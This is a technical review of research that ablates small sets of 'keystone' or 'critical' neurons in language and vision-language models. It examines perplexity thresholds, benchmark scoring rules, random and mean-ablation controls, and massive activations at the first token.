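The small Llama model answered three of the five questions with "ettoettoetto" and the other two, which asked what 2 + 2 is and which planet is largest, with "omingomingoming". Because the output changed with the question, some information about the input was still reaching the last layer. Five questions are too few to tell whether that information was useful.

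The intact models' replies are not all good either. Asked for 2 + 2, the intact 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that this is a simple arithmetic problem most people can solve with ease, but it gave no number. It seems to have continued the question as if it were a passage from an article, perhaps because the researchers left out the formatting used for chat models. The contrast with the damaged model is still obvious, but the replies from before the damage don't show the model at its best.

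### All four neurons, or none

Qin and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and found that models stay close to normal until a particular neuron is removed, and then fail suddenly. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and measured the probability of the token "Paris." With one critical neuron removed it was 74 percent, and with two removed it was 46 percent and "Paris" was still the model's first choice. With all three removed it was 0.0005 percent, slightly less than uniform guessing would give, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

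Their test of every subset of four critical neurons in two small Llama models shows the same jump. These are the perplexities on 1,000 samples from WikiText-103:

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 13.44 to 13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 13.86 to 14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 15.39 to 30.22 |
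| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the four neurons' effects were independent, removing each one would multiply perplexity by the same factor whether or not the others were still there. For the smaller model, the four individual factors multiply to about 1.09, which would give a perplexity of 19.6. The measured perplexity with all four removed is about 80,000 times higher.

Part of this pattern follows from how the search works. If removing the first three neurons on the list had caused a tenfold rise in perplexity on the search text, the search would have stopped there. But the procedure doesn't guarantee such a large last step. Perplexity went from 25 to over a million, when it could have risen only from nine times the normal value to eleven. The other groups of three were fairly harmless to remove, which the procedure doesn't guarantee either.

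In their slides, Qin and colleagues describe the neurons as a "highly interdependent computational unit". The subset test suggests almost the opposite. If each neuron depended on the other three, losing any one of them would break the unit. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, any single survivor is enough to keep perplexity below 25. The neurons look more like backups for one another, each able to do most of a job that the model can't do without. (In their paper, Qin and colleagues do mention that the remaining neurons can partly compensate.)

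The same kind of threshold appears when researchers weaken the neurons instead of removing them. Halving the neurons' activations barely affected Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but reducing them to 30 percent of normal strength raised its perplexity to 2,194. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, perplexity was 9.91 at half strength and 11,940 at 30 percent. Both models therefore break down somewhere between 50 and 30 percent of normal strength.

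Qin and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the activations, which did far less damage than setting them to zero. Perplexity in the Llama model rose to 25.8 with reversed signs, compared with 3.85 million at zero. The size of these activations apparently matters much more than their sign.

Models seem more sensitive to changes in keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues multiplied these neurons' outputs by various factors in two Qwen2.5 models and measured a weighted average of the four benchmark scores. The average dropped steeply after fairly modest changes in either direction. The two experiments used different models, neurons and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. The choice of measure may well matter, because Qin and colleagues measured only perplexity in their subset and weakening tests, and a model with a perplexity of 25 may or may not be able to answer a question.

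### Two stages of collapse in models that describe images

Lu and colleagues removed neurons from the gate projection of LLaVA-1.5-7b one at a time, tracking both perplexity and the CLIP score, which measures how well a caption matches its image. Perplexity stayed stable through the first four removals, then jumped from its normal level of about 2 to 8,560 with the fifth. The CLIP score makes the threshold look less sudden, because on photographs of cars it had already fallen from 31 to 21 after four removals.

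InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b went through the same two stages on a different scale. Its CLIP score fell from 30 to 20 as the first 1,100 neurons were removed, while perplexity rose modestly. At 1,200 neurons, perplexity reached 76 and the model produced output such as "and, and". Lu and colleagues call the first stage "expressive degradation" and the second "complete collapse". Once a model reached the second stage, it failed on plain text as well as on images.

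By the researchers' cutoff of 22, LLaVA's captions matched the cars no better than random text before perplexity had changed at all. Outputs in the first stage already contained unintelligible fragments such as "archivi" and "sierp 2013". The captions got steadily worse, while perplexity stayed flat and then rose suddenly. The sharp thresholds that Qin and colleagues report may therefore be partly a result of measuring the damage with perplexity.

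Lu and colleagues interpret the first stage as a loss of expression with comprehension largely intact, and compare it to expressive aphasia, in which people understand language but struggle to produce it. Their evidence for comprehension is the stable perplexity, but another of their experiments shows that this evidence is weak. When they removed 4,000 of the 4,096 neurons in the module that passes image information to LLaVA's language model, the captions for cars matched the images no better than chance, yet perplexity only doubled, from 2.26 to 4.52. If perplexity stays that low when hardly any information about the image gets through, low perplexity can't show that the model still understands the image.

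The same experiments show that damage to the vision components causes a different kind of failure, in which the model still writes fluently but its description no longer fits the picture. In LLaVA, this required damaging between 61 and 97 percent of the connecting module or between 17 and 30 percent of the vision encoder. InstructBLIP's connecting module was easier to disrupt, and damaging 30 to 150 of its 9,216 neurons was enough. A fluent caption about the wrong object has a low CLIP score and a stable perplexity, as does garbled text in the first stage. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these are different failures and that somebody has to look at the captions to tell them apart.

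In the gate projection, LLaVA collapsed after the removal of five neurons (one more than in the down-projection) for all ten categories of image, while InstructBLIP collapsed after between 1,200 for cars and 10,600 for trains. Lu and colleagues support their view that InstructBLIP is more robust by pointing out that it also resists jailbreaks better. Attacks that try to get forbidden answers succeed 33 percent of the time on InstructBLIP, compared with 89 percent on LLaVA. But how often a model refuses has no obvious connection to how well it tolerates missing neurons. The difference of more than two hundredfold is surprising because both models contain versions of the same language model, Vicuna, with identical dimensions. The gradient term in InstructBLIP's ranking could explain much of the difference.

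They also call the InstructBLIP sets extremely small, based on dividing 1,200 neurons by about seven billion parameters. Each neuron is a whole row of parameters, so the two counts are in different units. The gate projections have 352,256 outputs, and 1,200 is 0.34 percent of them. The largest down-projection set, 14,400 neurons for trains, is 11 percent of the 131,072 down-projection neurons. The trains category needed several times more neurons than any other, perhaps because perplexity rose too gradually to trigger a rule that requires a tenfold jump in one step.

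It is unclear whether removing gate neurons causes empty replies or repeated characters. In their LLaVA results, Lu and colleagues report empty replies after removing these neurons, so they couldn't compute a CLIP score. Later in the paper, they attribute the empty replies to the down-projection and repeated characters to the gate. Both count as a collapse, but they would look very different to a user.

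### Zero accuracy with almost normal perplexity

Qwen3-8B is the most puzzling case because, judging by perplexity, it can still predict English text quite well after losing the ability to answer benchmark questions. Ji and colleagues found that removing 126 neurons reduced its accuracy to zero on four benchmarks, from 82.1 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 94.2 on MATH500, 84.2 on MGSM and 66.9 on EvalPlus. Its perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, which means that the damaged model gives the actual next token about 81 percent of the probability that the intact model gave it, on a geometric average. On WikiText-2 the figure is 66 percent.

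Qwen2.5-0.5B's perplexity on C4 rises even less, from 31.94 to 36.95, but the starting value is suspect. The same model with random neurons removed has a perplexity of 21.23, and random damage is unlikely to have improved it that much. On WikiText-2, its perplexity rises from 19.79 to 48.55, which may be closer to the real effect.

The same model can have similar perplexity but very different accuracy, depending on which neurons are removed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing the keystone neurons raised C4 perplexity to 521, and removing the same number of random neurons raised it to 501. MMLU accuracy fell from 47.7 percent to zero in the first case but only to 45.8 percent in the second.

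One possible reason is that errors accumulate as the model continues from its own output. If each new token had a 1 percent chance of sending the text off course for good, a 20-token answer would stay on course 82 percent of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1 percent. This could easily ruin long mathematical solutions. It is a less natural explanation for MMLU, where the prompt calls for brief reasoning or none, although Qwen3 models often reason at length before they answer.

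The tests also differ from web text in their format. A chat model normally receives a question inside special markers and writes its reply after another marker. If the removed neurons matter most at those markers, the model could fail every benchmark and still predict ordinary articles almost as well as before. Ji and colleagues don't print any replies from their damaged models, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-8B produced gibberish, endless repetition or sensible text without the required final line.

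### What the benchmarks count as a success

Every benchmark in these studies requires readable text, so a model that can only print backslashes fails all of them for the same reason. Losing "all tasks" therefore doesn't show that the model has separately lost the ability to do mathematics, write programs, recall facts and follow instructions.

The scoring rules of Qin and colleagues make this problem worse, because some of them hardly measure the ability in question:

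| Benchmark | Intended ability | What counts as a success | Maximum reply in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | The correct letter in one exact sentence | 50 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | The correct option, with some freedom in format | 50 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | Any word from the correct answer | 50 |
| MATH | Mathematics | A final answer equivalent to the correct one | 512 |
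| IFEval | Following instructions | A reply that meets every instruction in the prompt | 512 |
| HumanEval | Programming | Code that can be extracted, whether or not it works | 512 |
| MGSM | Multilingual mathematics | At least two of six signs of mathematical reasoning | 512 |

On HumanEval, Qin and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains a block of code or a Python function definition. They don't run the code, so a function that always returns the wrong result would pass. Their MGSM test uses only the English problems from that multilingual benchmark, and it doesn't check the answers. A program searches each reply for six signs of mathematical reasoning, including arithmetic symbols, words such as "first" and "next", and two digits joined by an operator. A reply passes if it contains at least two of the six. The expression "3+4" contains both an arithmetic symbol and two digits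 joined by an operator, so it would apparently pass on its own.

Under these lenient rules, the zeros indicate a more severe failure than writing bad code, because the damaged models wrote nothing that even looked like code. But this also means the zeros measure a failure to produce certain kinds of text, and provide no separate evidence about programming or mathematics.

On five of the seven benchmarks, Qin and colleagues also filter out poor replies before scoring, with a looser filter for SimpleQA. On IFEval, for example, a reply fails automatically if it is too repetitive or incoherent. This rule is reasonable, because otherwise a broken model could get credit for following an instruction to keep its reply short when it had only produced a row of backslashes. But it also means that repetitive output scores zero on several benchmarks by definition.

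The intact models' scores show how much the results depend on answer format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 98.1 percent on MGSM, where it only had to show signs of reasoning, and 14.2 percent on MATH, where it had to reach the right answer within 512 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 18.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. It was trained to reason at length before answering, so it probably ran out of tokens before choosing an option. If a token limit can push an undamaged model below chance, a damaged model's score of zero is weak evidence that it has lost knowledge.

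### Measuring knowledge without asking for text

To find out whether a damaged model has lost its abilities or only the means to write, researchers would need tests that don't depend on a written reply. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because they could supply the words "The final answer is" and compare the probabilities the model gives to the available letters. Shuffling the options would guard against mistaking a bias toward one letter for a correct answer.

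Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters could reveal knowledge that the current tests miss. For example, a damaged model might give a backslash 99.99 percent of the probability and split the rest among the four letters, with the correct letter getting most of it. The model would answer with a backslash and have terrible perplexity, but it would still rank the correct letter above the other three. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, "Paris" ranked 30,698th, which suggests that the damage did more than raise the probability of one symbol. But Qin and colleagues don't report whether "Paris" still ranked above "London" and "Rome".

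Open-ended tasks have no answer letters to compare, so researchers could instead take two finished solutions to the same problem, one correct and one with a wrong step, and measure which one the model assigns a higher probability. For programming, they could use a working function and a copy with one bug. A model with no relevant ability would favor the correct version about half the time. Scores could also differ between subjects, whereas a model that can't write would score zero on every task that requires a written answer.

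A further experiment could show when the neurons are needed. Ablation works token by token, so researchers could switch the neurons off only while the model processes a question, or only while it generates the answer. If the model failed in the first case, it would not have processed the question properly. Failure in the second case would mean the problem lay in retrieving or writing the answer, and the comparison of letters could help to tell which.

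Qwen3-8B would be the best model to test first, because its perplexity suggests that much of its language ability remains. If it still chose the right letter about 80 percent of the time with all 126 neurons off, its score of zero on MMLU would be due to its inability to write an answer. If it fell to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, the model would also need these neurons to use its knowledge.

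## Is the collapse specific to these neurons, or does the method produce it?

Zeroing a steadily active neuron gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training. The model might collapse because of those inputs, regardless of what the neuron normally contributes.

This objection is serious for keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues plotted every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its mean activation and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The keystone neurons had large means and varied little from token to token, so of all the neurons, zero ablation moves them furthest from their normal state.

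Ablation can do harm in two ways, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. It removes the information that the neuron carried about the text, and it pushes the model's internal values outside their usual range, which acts like added noise. Writing in any constant removes the same information, but the amount of noise depends on the constant. For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, writing in the constant *c* changes the activation by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of

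$$\sqrt{(\mu - c)^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If a neuron's activation has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4, zero ablation changes it by about 40.2 (root mean square) and mean ablation changes it by 4. A model that collapses under zero ablation but works under mean ablation must depend on the large constant value, not the small variations around it. If it collapses under both, the variations probably matter too.

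### Choosing a better replacement value

The same paper measured how much the choice of value matters. The researchers removed randomly chosen attention neurons from several models and wrote in zero, the mean, a value from some other input, or the neuron's most common value, which they call "peak ablation". These are the percentages of next tokens that two language models predicted correctly after losing half their attention neurons:

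| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Value from a random input | 26.0 to 29.9 | 17.9 to 27.0 |

Zero did almost as well as the mean because the activations of most of these neurons are spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero. The choice should matter much more for the minority of neurons whose activations are centred elsewhere, and keystone neurons belong to that minority because of how the search selects them. The small gap in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much the choice matters for keystone neurons.

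The mean can also be a poor replacement, because it may be a value the neuron rarely produces. The paper shows a neuron whose activations cluster around two separate values, and the mean of such a neuron can fall between them. Resampling avoids this by using a value the neuron produced on some input. However, that value carries information about the wrong text, which could explain why resampling did the most damage here. The researchers took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so the values may not have been typical of ordinary writing.

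A learned constant is a stronger test. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the researchers choose the constant that keeps the model's average loss as low as possible:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, a = c)\big]$$

A learned constant gives the lowest average loss of any constant on the same data, so the remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant. Using one also answers the objection in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) that zero is an arbitrary value. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report trying a learned constant on the neurons they found.

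### Removing equal numbers of random neurons

In each of their 19 models, Ji and colleagues also zeroed as many random neurons as there were keystone neurons. Accuracy on MMLU never fell by more than 3.6 percentage points, compared with a fall to zero for the keystone neurons. But in seven models, random removal did substantial damage on the competition problems of MATH500:

| Model | Random neurons removed | MATH500 (%) | MMLU (%) |
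|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7,001 | 94.6 → 58.0 | 85.7 → 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 94.2 → 63.8 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 81.6 → 58.6 | 47.7 → 45.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 | 72.0 → 54.0 | 53.0 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 84.8 → 68.0 | 71.1 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11,483 | 97.2 → 82.6 | 86.5 → 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,090 | 89.2 → 75.2 | 65.4 → 64.5 |

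These seven models are all the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models in the study. In the other 12 models, the MATH500 score fell by at most six points. Most of the seven write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so small errors could accumulate or the reply could reach the length limit.

Even so, the result for Qwen3-8B is odd. With 126 random neurons removed from about 1.2 million, it solved 152 fewer of the 500 problems, while its score on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, rose slightly. The random set may have included an unusually important neuron, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ji and colleagues report one score per model and don't mention how many random sets they drew.

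The number of draws matters because random sets can vary widely in how much damage their removal does. Qin and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 1,000 neurons from the up-projection of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Removing a set raised perplexity from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Most sets must therefore have done much less damage than the average, while a few did far more, so a single draw could easily have missed those few.

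Random removal looks less harmless when judged by perplexity. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing 2,090 random neurons raised C4 perplexity from 27 to 417. This fifteenfold rise counts as a collapse under the tenfold rule of Qin and colleagues, although the model lost less than one point on MMLU. In Mixtral-8x7B, perplexity fell from 40 to 25 after random removal, which is hard to believe. The accuracy scores are better evidence in this control, and they show a very large difference between removing keystone neurons and removing random ones.

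### Neurons in the same matrix and neurons with large weights

Removing keystone neurons might do so much damage only because they belong to an important matrix. To test this, Ji and colleagues removed random neurons from one type of matrix at a time, 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,077 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the Llama model, the worst result came from removing up-projection neurons, which lowered the MATH500 score from 49.6 to 45.0 percent.

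In the Qwen model, removing 1,077 random key neurons lowered MATH500 from 74.8 to 62.8 percent, the largest drop in this experiment. The drop may reflect the larger share removed, because the model has only 512 key neurons in each of its 28 layers, so 1,077 is 7.5 percent of them but only 0.2 percent of the up-neurons. Some scores rose, with MMLU going from 75.7 to 79.5 after the removal of 1,077 up-neurons, so differences of three or four points between settings mean little.

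Qin and colleagues ran similar controls, masking the neurons with the highest noise scores in the up and gate projections. They describe the damage as mild, within one order of magnitude, but masking 1,000 of these neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both increases exceed the researchers' own tenfold threshold. In the smaller model, masking only ten neurons quadrupled perplexity to 73.6, while masking ten random up-neurons had no visible effect.

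The down-projection still stands out, because masking four neurons there raised perplexity above a million in the smaller model, but the damage is not confined to that matrix. The random control for the gate projection also seems to be missing, since the values printed for it match those for the highest-scoring up- and gate neurons and have no standard deviations. Qin and colleagues do not report removing random neurons from the down-projection alone, which would be the closest comparison for their critical neurons.

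In the attention matrices of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the noise score was no better than chance at finding neurons whose removal harms the model. Masking the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons gave a perplexity of 24.4, and masking 1,000 random ones gave an average of 28.2.

Ji and colleagues also tested neurons with large weights. A neuron computes its activation by multiplying its weights with the input, so large weights are one route to a large activation. Removing high-norm neurons, in the same number as the keystone neurons, gave these results:

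| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 71.3 → 67.6 | 75.7 → 45.2 |
| MATH500 (%) | 49.6 → 29.5 | 74.8 → 10.8 |
| MGSM (%) | 79.2 → 64.5 | 87.0 → 32.4 |
| EvalPlus (%) | 53.2 → 44.3 | 63.2 → 20.0 |
| C4 perplexity | 11.8 → 13.6 | 12.4 → 14.6 |

The Qwen model lost about 86 percent of its MATH500 score while its perplexity rose by only 17 percent. So a model can lose most of a skill without losing its keystone neurons, unless the high-norm set included some of them. Ji and colleagues don't report how much the two sets overlap.

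They also don't explain how they chose the high-norm neurons. Ranking neurons by norm should give the same set every time, yet their results have error ranges, even for perplexity. They may have drawn several sets from a larger pool of high-norm neurons, in which case some sets would have left out the neurons with the largest weights.

A more direct comparison would use neurons that are as active as the keystone neurons but did not make the list for all four prompts. Ji and colleagues report no such test. They write that keystone neurons are "not an arbitrary high-activation subset", but they base this on a comparison with random neurons, most of which have low activations.

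### How many random neurons does it take?

To find out how much random damage a model can take, Ji and colleagues removed ever larger random sets from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Neurons removed | MMLU (%) | MATH500 (%) | MGSM (%) | EvalPlus (%) | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 11.8 |
| 1,408 random | 70.5 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 53.7 | 12.0 |
| 8,576 random | 57.9 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 14.9 |
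| 14,272 random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 random | 21.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 random | 18.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 447 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |

All four scores reach zero only when 144,064 neurons are removed, 1,600 times the size of the keystone set. But the model is already practically useless at 43,136, about 480 times the size of the set, where it scores almost nothing on three benchmarks and below chance on the fourth.

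The larger random sets contain some keystone neurons. A random 3 percent of the network should include about three of the 90, and a random 10 percent about nine. These neurons may cause some of the damage in the lower rows.

The sweep rules out the idea that any 90 neurons would do. It doesn't rule out the objection about strange inputs, because zeroing a typical random neuron changes very little. Suppose that the disturbances from different neurons point in unrelated directions. Their squares then add up, and 90 neurons with activations *k* times the typical size disturb the model as much as 90*k*² typical neurons. The keystone set would match 144,064 random neurons if

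$$k = \sqrt{\frac{144{,}064}{90}} \approx 40$$

To match 43,136 random neurons, *k* would have to be about 22. If keystone activations are 20 to 40 times larger than typical ones, the size of the disturbance alone could explain the whole difference in the number of neurons. This calculation is rough, because activations in different matrices are not directly comparable and changes of the same size can have different effects later in the network. But Ji and colleagues already have the activations, so they could easily measure the ratio.

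### Replacing keystone neurons with their neighbours

Ji and colleagues also replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix type. All four benchmark scores again fell to zero in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perplexity on C4 rose to about 3,650 in the Llama model, seven times the value after zeroing, and to about 12,800 in the Qwen model.

They conclude that the result doesn't depend on zero masking. That is strictly correct, but the test is close to zero masking because most neighbours have activations near zero. After the replacement, the later layers receive a small, fluctuating value that is irrelevant noise instead of a large, steady one.

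The swap may have worked differently in the attention output and the down-projection. If the neurons there are input channels, as the counts suggest, copying a neighbour's weights would keep the large activation but send it into the residual stream in the wrong direction. That would also be a severe disturbance, and could explain why the Llama model did worse with the swap than with zeros. In either case, the test shows that a random neighbour can't replace a keystone neuron, but it doesn't show whether the model collapses from lost information or from a large disturbance.

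### Constants that also break the model

The best reply to the objection is a different experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Instead of setting the keystone neurons to zero, Ji and colleagues fixed them at values taken from their activations while the model answered one of the four detection prompts. They used either each neuron's mean over the whole answer or its value at the first generated token. The model scored zero on all four benchmarks in all eight versions of the experiment, two for each prompt.

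Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the precise value of these neurons' activations at each token, and that a realistic constant is not enough. If so, the collapse does not happen just because the activations are set to zero.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own finding that keystone neurons vary little. If the activations stay close to their means, replacing them with those means should change them only slightly, so a complete collapse is surprising. The model may really be that sensitive to small errors in 90 neurons at once, but the description of the experiment doesn't rule out less interesting explanations.

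One possibility is that the replacement overwrote activations at the start of the prompt, where some can be far larger than anywhere else. Both kinds of constant come from generated tokens, so they would be much smaller than those early values. The researchers say they replaced activations "during generation", which doesn't make clear whether they also did so while the model was reading the prompt.

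Some of the replacement values may also have had the wrong sign. The only average that Ji and colleagues define in their method is the average of absolute values. If they used it here, every neuron with a steadily negative activation would have received a positive value of the same size. Wrong signs can't fully explain the collapse, because the constants from the first generated token also caused one, and those presumably kept their signs.

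To check for mistakes in the code, the researchers could record the keystone activations during one answer and then write the same values back, token by token. The answer should be identical. It would also help to know the perplexity of the models with constants, because Ji and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Scaling a neuron's output is a less drastic test than replacing it, because scaling preserves the pattern of activations from token to token. When Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of the keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models, modest changes in either direction sharply reduced performance. Performance declined much more gradually when they scaled the same number of random neurons, and it fell badly only at extreme factors.

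The losses from raising the outputs matter most for the objection, since amplification doesn't move any neuron closer to zero. But the comparison with random neurons has the same flaw as before. Multiplying an activation of 40 by 1.1 adds 4, while multiplying an activation of 0.5 by 1.1 adds only 0.05, so the second neuron would need a factor of 9 to change as much as the first. We would therefore expect the gentler decline for random neurons even if only the size of the change mattered.

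Ji and colleagues also infer that training has "tightly calibrated" the keystone outputs. The scaling test shows that the finished model is sensitive to these values, but not that training set them unusually precisely. Showing that would require tracking the values over the course of training, or comparing the effects of equal-sized changes to other neurons.

### Rounding errors and a suspicious zero

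A collapse could also result from numerical error. Researchers usually run these models with 16-bit numbers, whose largest value is 65,504, and an extreme activation might exceed that limit or cause large rounding errors. Qin and colleagues repeated their masking experiment on three small models using 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. The results were almost identical; Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, reached a perplexity of 1.59 million at all three precisions. They also found no infinite or undefined values in any layer.

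This rules out rounding errors as the cause. Qin and colleagues' further conclusion, that the critical neurons are not merely "scale outliers", doesn't follow, because a neuron with an activation of 300 among neighbours close to 1 is an outlier in scale at any precision. The model may depend on it for that reason.

They also compared the "RMSNorm value" of each layer before and after masking and report an average change of exactly zero in all three models at all three precisions. If this value is the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, which RMSNorm divides by, the result is puzzling, because removing a neuron with a very large output should change that size a lot. For example, a vector with one entry of 300 and 2,047 entries of 1 has a root-mean-square size of about 6.7. Without the large entry, it is about 1.

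Increases in some layers could in principle cancel decreases in others, but hardly to exactly zero in nine separate tests. It is much more likely that Qin and colleagues measured something that masking can't change. They don't define the RMSNorm value any further, and at least two quantities would fit:

- The learned scale factors in RMSNorm are stored weights. Masking leaves all stored weights alone, so the difference would be exactly zero.
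- The size of the vector after the division, but before the scale factors come in, is always 1 apart from a tiny correction. Its change would be zero or a rounding error.

The exact zeros fit the stored scale factors best. The researchers' published code should show which quantity was measured, but neither could reveal a problem with normalisation. The zeros also can't mean that the vectors coming out of RMSNorm stayed the same, because the model computes its predictions from the last of those vectors, and its predictions changed completely.

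Qin and colleagues also removed the normalisation step from one position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the four critical neurons masked. Perplexity stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, and they conclude that unstable normalisation doesn't cause the collapse. But each test left the other normalisation steps in place, and those could still cause it. They also give no result for a model with a step removed and its critical neurons intact. A trained model may well break without one of its normalisation steps, in which case the high perplexity would not be evidence about the neurons.

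### Which objections survive

Removing an equally small group of neurons does not always break a model. Random removal leaves most accuracy scores nearly intact, and even the drop in the Qwen3 models' MATH500 scores is far from a collapse. Arithmetic errors are not a plausible explanation for the collapse either, at least in the small models tested.

The critical neurons of Qin and colleagues may still supply little more than a large constant. Reversing the sign of the neurons' activations changes them twice as much as setting them to zero, yet does far less damage, so the size of the change can't by itself explain the collapse. The model seems to depend on large values in these neurons, but how those values vary with the text may not matter much. Mean ablation would test this directly, but Qin and colleagues didn't try it.

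For the keystone neurons, the evidence suggests that the method is not what causes the collapse, because the model still collapsed when Ji and colleagues set the neurons to constant values. But they tested only one model, reported no perplexity scores, and did not make clear how they treated the prompt, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. The case would be much stronger if the model still collapsed with a learned constant for each neuron, optimised jointly.

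The most serious remaining objection is that an equally large disturbance to other neurons might break the model just as thoroughly. None of the controls match the size of the disturbance to the keystone neurons. The obvious way to match it is to write constants into random neurons. If zeroing a keystone neuron changes its activation by 40, the researchers could shift the activation of a random neuron in the same matrix by 40. If the model collapsed after 90 such shifts, the keystone neurons would be unusually active but not otherwise special, whereas if it kept working, the choice of neurons would matter.

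Resampling would test whether these neurons carry information about the particular text. The researchers could run the model on an unrelated question and copy the keystone activations from that run into the original one, at the matching token positions. If the model still answered correctly, that would show it needs values of roughly the right size at each position, but not values computed from the question it is answering. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the copied values might be incompatible with the model's other activations.

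An even easier test would be to mask the neurons at every token except the first, where activations are often extreme. If the model did not collapse, it would depend on these neurons mainly for what they do at the start of the text, and it would be wrong to describe them as active contributors to every answer. The test is especially easy for the sets found by Qin and colleagues, which contain at most 45 neurons.

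Even if the disturbance fully explained the collapse, a model that stops working when 90 numbers are wrong would still be fragile. But Ji and colleagues would have no basis for calling the neurons a "structurally indispensable backbone" that supports the model's abilities, because a large enough error can break a system even when it occurs in a part that does very little.

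## Why does losing so few neurons break everything?

Two explanations cover most of the evidence. The spike explanation is that the removed neurons write a few enormous numbers into the residual stream at the start of the text, and later layers can't work without these numbers. The steady-signal explanation, which Ji and colleagues favour, is that the neurons are strongly active at every token and carry signals that the rest of the network needs all the time. Both could be true, of different neurons. The spike explanation has more evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from experiments on the residual stream itself, so applying it to keystone or critical neurons is an inference.

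### Enormous numbers at the first token

In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A model can save memory and computation on very long texts by keeping only a window of recent tokens, but because of this attention pattern, its accuracy is poor once the opening tokens leave the window. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that ordinary models needed several of those opening tokens in memory to keep their perplexity stable.

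Attention sinks probably form because of the softmax function, which makes the weights in an attention head add up to one. When no earlier token is relevant, the head still has to put that weight somewhere, and the first token is available to every later one. If the first token's value vector is small, attending to it adds little to the head's output.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found extreme numbers in the same place. They call an entry of the residual stream a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. Such entries are very rare, with at most four among roughly 40,000 in their example from LLaMA2-7B, and they always sit in the same few channels:

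| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

The values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B had a mean size of 1,277.5 and a standard deviation of only 14.6. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore tried two replacements. At the layer where the massive activations first appear, they set them either to zero or to their own mean, and left everything else alone:

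| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy (%) | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Perplexity here is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is the average over five sets of multiple-choice questions. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. So these models need the massive activations, but only as constants, much like a fixed bias term in a layer.

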